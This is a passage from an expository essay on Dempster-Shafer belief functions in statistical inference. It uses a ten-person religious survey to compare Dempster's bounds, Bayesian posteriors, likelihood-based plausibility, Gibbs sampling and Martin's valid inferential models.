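With one Catholic respondent, "most people are Catholic" therefore has a belief of 1/2 and a plausibility of 1. With one Protestant respondent instead, it would have a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1/2.

Fisher's fiducial argument does not cover this case, because the respondent's religion and U together give a range for θ rather than a single value.

### Ten respondents

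The listener can treat the ten answers as independent sources and combine them by Dempster's rule. Each respondent has their own U. θ must be at least as large as every Catholic's U and smaller than every Protestant's. This is possible only if the seven Catholics have the seven lowest positions, so the rule drops all other cases. If k of n respondents are Catholic, and U₍ₖ₎ is the k-th lowest position, what remains is the random interval

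U₍ₖ₎ ≤ θ < U₍ₖ₊₁₎

Dropping the other cases does not change the distribution of the ordered positions, because each respondent was equally likely to have any of them. The interval lies entirely above x if fewer than k positions are at or below x, and at least partly above x if no more than k are. Each position is at or below x with probability x, so

Bel(θ > x) = Σ C(n, j) xʲ (1 − x)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from 0 to k − 1

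where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j respondents from n. For the plausibility, the sum runs up to k.

With seven Catholics out of ten and x = 1/2, the terms up to j = 6 sum to 848/1024, and the next term is 120/1024. Belief in a Catholic majority is therefore 848/1024, or 0.83, and its plausibility is 968/1024, or 0.95.

A uniform prior for θ gives a posterior probability of 0.89, which lies between the two bounds. The lower end of the random interval has the same distribution as the posterior from a uniform prior after six Catholics and three Protestants, and the upper end matches the posterior after seven Catholics and two Protestants. The actual data are seven Catholics and three Protestants, which is one more Catholic than in the first case and one more Protestant than in the second.

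The gap of 0.12 is the probability that the random interval contains 1/2. The interval's average width is 1/(n + 1), so a larger survey narrows it.

The belief is also related to a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if a given hypothesis is true. If exactly half the population were Catholic, the probability of seven or more Catholics among ten respondents would be 176/1024, or 0.17, which is 1 minus the belief. Dempster gives a similar example of a batch with 24 defective items when the advertised average is 16. The p-value is 0.037, of which his analysis treats 0.022 as evidence that the true average is below 16 and about 0.014 as "don't know".

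### Why the rule discards so much

Before the answers came in, any seven of the ten respondents could have had the lowest positions. Only one of these C(10, 7) = 120 possible groups fits the answers, so the conflict K is 119/120.

The conflict arises because the rule draws the ten positions without regard to the answers and then discards the draws that do not fit them. It does not reflect disagreement between respondents, since a country with both Catholics and Protestants can produce any mixture of answers. K depends only on how the answers divide. It is 0 if all ten respondents are Catholic and 251/252 if five are, though an even split is hardly suspicious.

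### Does U stay uniform?

The calculation assumes that U still has a uniform distribution after the respondent has answered. *Dempster-Shafer Theory and Statistical Inference with Weak Beliefs* (Martin, Zhang and Liu, 2010) calls this the "continue to believe" assumption, and it is the step critics reject.

To a Bayesian, the answer is evidence about U. If only 10% of the population were Catholic, a Catholic respondent would have to be in the first tenth of the list. After a Catholic answer, the probability density of U at u is proportional to the prior probability that θ is at least u. The density stays uniform only if the listener was already certain that everyone was Catholic. With a uniform prior for θ, the expected value of U drops from 1/2 to 1/3.

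The bounds can therefore exclude a reasonable posterior. Suppose the listener started with a uniform prior and then learned that 500 of 1,000 people in an earlier survey were Catholic. After the ten new answers, the posterior probability of a Catholic majority is about 0.55, well below the belief of 0.83.

Dempster can reply that this listener has another source of evidence and should combine it with the new survey. Jacob, Gong and colleagues (2019) confirm in *A Gibbs sampler for a class of random convex polytopes* that combining the random sets with a prior by Dempster's rule gives exactly the Bayesian posterior. For someone without a prior, Dempster treats the sampling model and the observed data as two independent sources. He leaves users to judge whether to accept this, which he describes as a question of "how much to trust model assumptions".

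Shafer replies, as he did about independence, that Bayesian conditioning also requires a judgement that old probabilities still hold in a new situation.

This doesn't show that U is still uniform after the answer. The 0.83 is a lower bound on a posterior only for someone who still considers U uniform, and someone with an ordinary prior for θ can do so only if they are certain that everyone is Catholic.

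### Other ways to represent the sampling

Jacob and colleagues describe another way to represent the survey. It replaces the list of inhabitants with a single uniform number U, which determines how many of the ten respondents are Catholic. For any θ, the number of Catholics has the same probabilities as before. Given seven Catholics, each U is again compatible with an interval of θ values. Each end of this interval has the same distribution as before, but the two ends now rise and fall together as U changes.

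The bounds for a Catholic majority are still 0.83 and 0.95, because each depends on only one end. But the belief that the share of Catholics is between 65% and 75% falls from 0.10 with ten numbers to 0.01 with one, while the plausibility is 0.51 in both representations. A Bayesian posterior cannot differ between the two, because it depends only on the prior and the probability of the data for each θ. The single-number version also has no conflict, which confirms that the conflict of 119/120 did not come from the answers themselves.

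Cuzzolin (2026), in *Statistical inference with belief functions*, considers this a fundamental weakness because nobody can observe U and the statistical model does not determine which U to use. For a survey, one can defend the ten-number version by pointing out that the listener chose ten people separately, but the order of the list is still imaginary.

The number of categories also matters. For three religions, Dempster uses a triangle with one corner for each religion. A point θ inside it represents the three shares. Lines from θ to the corners divide the triangle into three smaller ones, whose areas are proportional to the shares. The small triangle that a random point falls in determines the respondent's religion.

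Suppose the only respondent is Catholic. With two religions on the list, belief in a Catholic majority is 1/2. Adding a third religion that nobody has mentioned lowers that belief to 1/4. Jacob and colleagues find a similar effect with counts of 4 and 3 in two categories. Adding an empty third category changes the bounds on the first category's share, but not those on the ratio of the first two shares. Putting mass on the whole set avoids the principle of indifference's dependence on how we divide the outcomes, but a similar dependence returns when we bound an unknown parameter.

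The statistician John Aitchison raised another objection in the discussion of Dempster's 1968 paper. Suppose an urn contains either red and blue balls in equal numbers or red and green balls in equal numbers. Drawing a red ball should not affect our opinion about which mixture the urn contains, because red has probability 1/2 in either case. But in the triangle, one third of the points give red for both mixtures, one sixth only for the first, and one sixth only for the second. The rule discards the remaining third, which give red for neither. The interval for each mixture therefore shrinks from [0, 1] to [1/4, 3/4]. After ten red balls, drawn with replacement, it is about [0.496, 0.504], so the rule has turned complete ignorance into an almost exact even chance without any evidence about which mixture the urn contains.

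Denis Lindley raised Aitchison's example with Shafer in 1973. Shafer conceded the point and suggested a simpler method, in which the plausibility of each parameter value is its likelihood divided by the highest likelihood of any value. A set of values is as plausible as its most plausible member. Under this method, both urns keep a plausibility of 1.

This method has its own problem, because its result depends on whether the listener pools the data before or after forming beliefs. For a single respondent, it agrees with Dempster's analysis. Applied to all ten answers at once, it gives a belief of 0.56 and a plausibility of 1 for a Catholic majority. If the listener applies it to each answer separately and combines the results by Dempster's rule, the belief is 0.83 and the plausibility is 0.95.

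*Belief Functions and Parametric Models* (Shafer 2008, first presented in 1982) argues that the choice of representation should depend on the evidence for the statistical model. If we know only that the data are random, Dempster's triangle may be suitable. If the model comes from a known distribution of measurement errors, we should continue to believe that distribution. Scanty evidence may justify no more than the likelihood method. Shafer came to regard the general problem as artificial, because people rarely have evidence that the data follow one of a given set of distributions without knowing which.

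### Computation for several categories

With two categories, the bounds are sums of binomial probabilities. With three, each answer restricts θ to part of the triangle, and computing the bounds requires the distribution of the polygon where these parts overlap. Drawing random points and keeping only those that fit the data is impractical for a large survey, because almost none fit. Dempster suggested the computational problem to Persi Diaconis as a thesis topic in 1971, but the suggestion produced no result at the time.

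Jacob and colleagues, who include Dempster, solved it with a *Gibbs sampler*, a method that reaches a complicated distribution by redrawing one part at a time:

1. Choose any θ, and for each respondent draw a point from the small triangle that matches their answer.
2. Remove the points of one religion, and find the θ with the largest share for that religion that fits the remaining points.
3. Draw new points for that religion from its small triangle under this θ.
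4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each religion in turn, many times.

Every round of the Gibbs sampler produces a set of points that fits the data, so no draws are discarded. *Discussion of 'A Gibbs sampler for a class of random convex polytopes'* (Diaconis and Wang, 2021) gives the exact rate of convergence for two categories. With seven Catholics and three Protestants, the distance from the correct distribution is multiplied by 7/8 × 3/4, or about 0.66, in each round. For three or more categories, Jacob and colleagues had only simulations of the convergence rate.

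One application examines whether drainage pits under the tracks help people survive falls in the London Underground. Five of 21 people survived at stations without a pit and 18 of 32 at stations with one. A Bayesian analysis puts the probability of a positive association between pits and survival at 0.99. The sampler tracks belief and plausibility as the records come in, and the gap between them tends to shrink, though not with every record.

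Diaconis and Wang ask whether the random points have to be uniform, since uniform distributions can behave unexpectedly when there are many categories. For example, an even chance of seeing all 365 types takes about 2,287 draws if the types are equally common, but 191,844 draws under a uniform prior over their possible shares.

### Guaranteeing error rates

Many statisticians want a limit on how often a method would mislead them if they used it repeatedly. Martin and colleagues note that Dempster's bounds don't guarantee one. For example, a statistician might reject any hypothesis with a plausibility below 0.05. In a survey of 1,000 people, the plausibility that exactly half the population is Catholic can never exceed about 0.025, so the statistician would reject that hypothesis every time, even if it were true.

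Dempster noticed that exact values lose all plausibility in large samples. He took this to mean only that the data cannot support one precise value among infinitely many. He proposed instead testing "dull" hypotheses, which specify a range of values.

Martin and colleagues change the bounds by replacing each draw of U with a larger set around it, which enlarges the sets of compatible θ. Belief can then only fall, and plausibility can only rise. The resulting belief function is an *inferential model*. Sets that include every possible U would never give misleading results but would be useless, so the aim is to enlarge the sets no more than necessary.

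We can apply this to the single-number version of the survey. Let U* be the number that actually produced the result. The listener draws U and uses the interval centred on 1/2 with U as an endpoint, so U = 0.8 gives the interval from 0.2 to 0.8. The interval misses U* when U is closer to 1/2 than U* is. The probability of a miss exceeds 0.95 only if U* is below 0.025 or above 0.975, which happens in 5% of surveys, so a false hypothesis gets a belief of 0.95 or more in at most 5% of surveys. *Inferential models* (2012) proves that this guarantee holds whenever the random sets are nested, as these intervals are.

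| Method | Belief in a Catholic majority | Plausibility of a Catholic majority | Plausibility of exactly one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's ten positions | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Likelihood, all ten answers at once | 0.56 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Enlarged sets | 0.66 | 1 | 0.34 |
| Uniform prior | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0 |

The guarantee widens the interval for a Catholic majority from [0.83, 0.95] to [0.66, 1]. Cuzzolin objects that the method adds a second unobservable construction, the enlarged set, to the first. But the listener can check the error rate by simulating surveys, without believing that either construction is real.

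### Possibility measures

The newest versions produce *possibility measures*, which have nested focal sets, so the plausibility of a set is the highest plausibility of any of its members, as in the likelihood method. *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models* (2026) defines such a model as *valid* if, for every hypothesis and every α, the hypothesis gets a plausibility below α with probability at most α when it is true. The plausibilities of single values then behave like p-values. In the survey, the 0.34 for "exactly one half" is the probability of a result at least as lopsided as seven to three if the population is evenly divided.

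Martin (2025) argues in *Possibilistic inferential models* that no method that produces ordinary probabilities can give this guarantee. He relies on the *false confidence theorem* (Balch et al., 2019). If a method turns data into a probability density for a continuous θ, there are always false hypotheses to which it will very often give a high probability. Suppose exactly half the population is Catholic. The hypothesis that the share differs from one half by more than 0.1 percentage points is then false, but a listener with a uniform prior will give it a probability above 0.99 after any ten answers.

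A Bayesian can reply that a share so close to one half was very improbable under that prior, so the mistake would be rare if shares varied as the prior assumes. Martin answers that a hypothesis about a narrow range can still be true, and that false confidence also affects hypotheses that look ordinary. The Bayesian reply works for someone with good reasons for the prior, but Martin's method is for people who have no prior information.

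Valid models can be precise in large samples. Martin reviews a result that, as data accumulate, the plausibilities approach a bell-shaped curve and the method becomes as efficient as the standard ones. He also extends the approach to prediction and to problems without a full statistical model. Research in 2026 has concentrated on getting the most information out of valid models. One example is *Efficient inferential models and their fiducial connections* (2026), which returns to Fisher's argument. *Valid and efficient possibilistic fusion* (2026) deals with combining sources. Dempster's rule can destroy validity because it intersects the focal sets, which makes them smaller again.

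An error-rate guarantee limits how often false hypotheses get high belief over many surveys, but it does not bound the posterior that one person should reach from a single survey. For example, the listener who knows about the earlier survey of 1,000 people gives a Catholic majority a probability of 0.55, which is below even the enlarged sets' belief of 0.66 but does not violate the guarantee.
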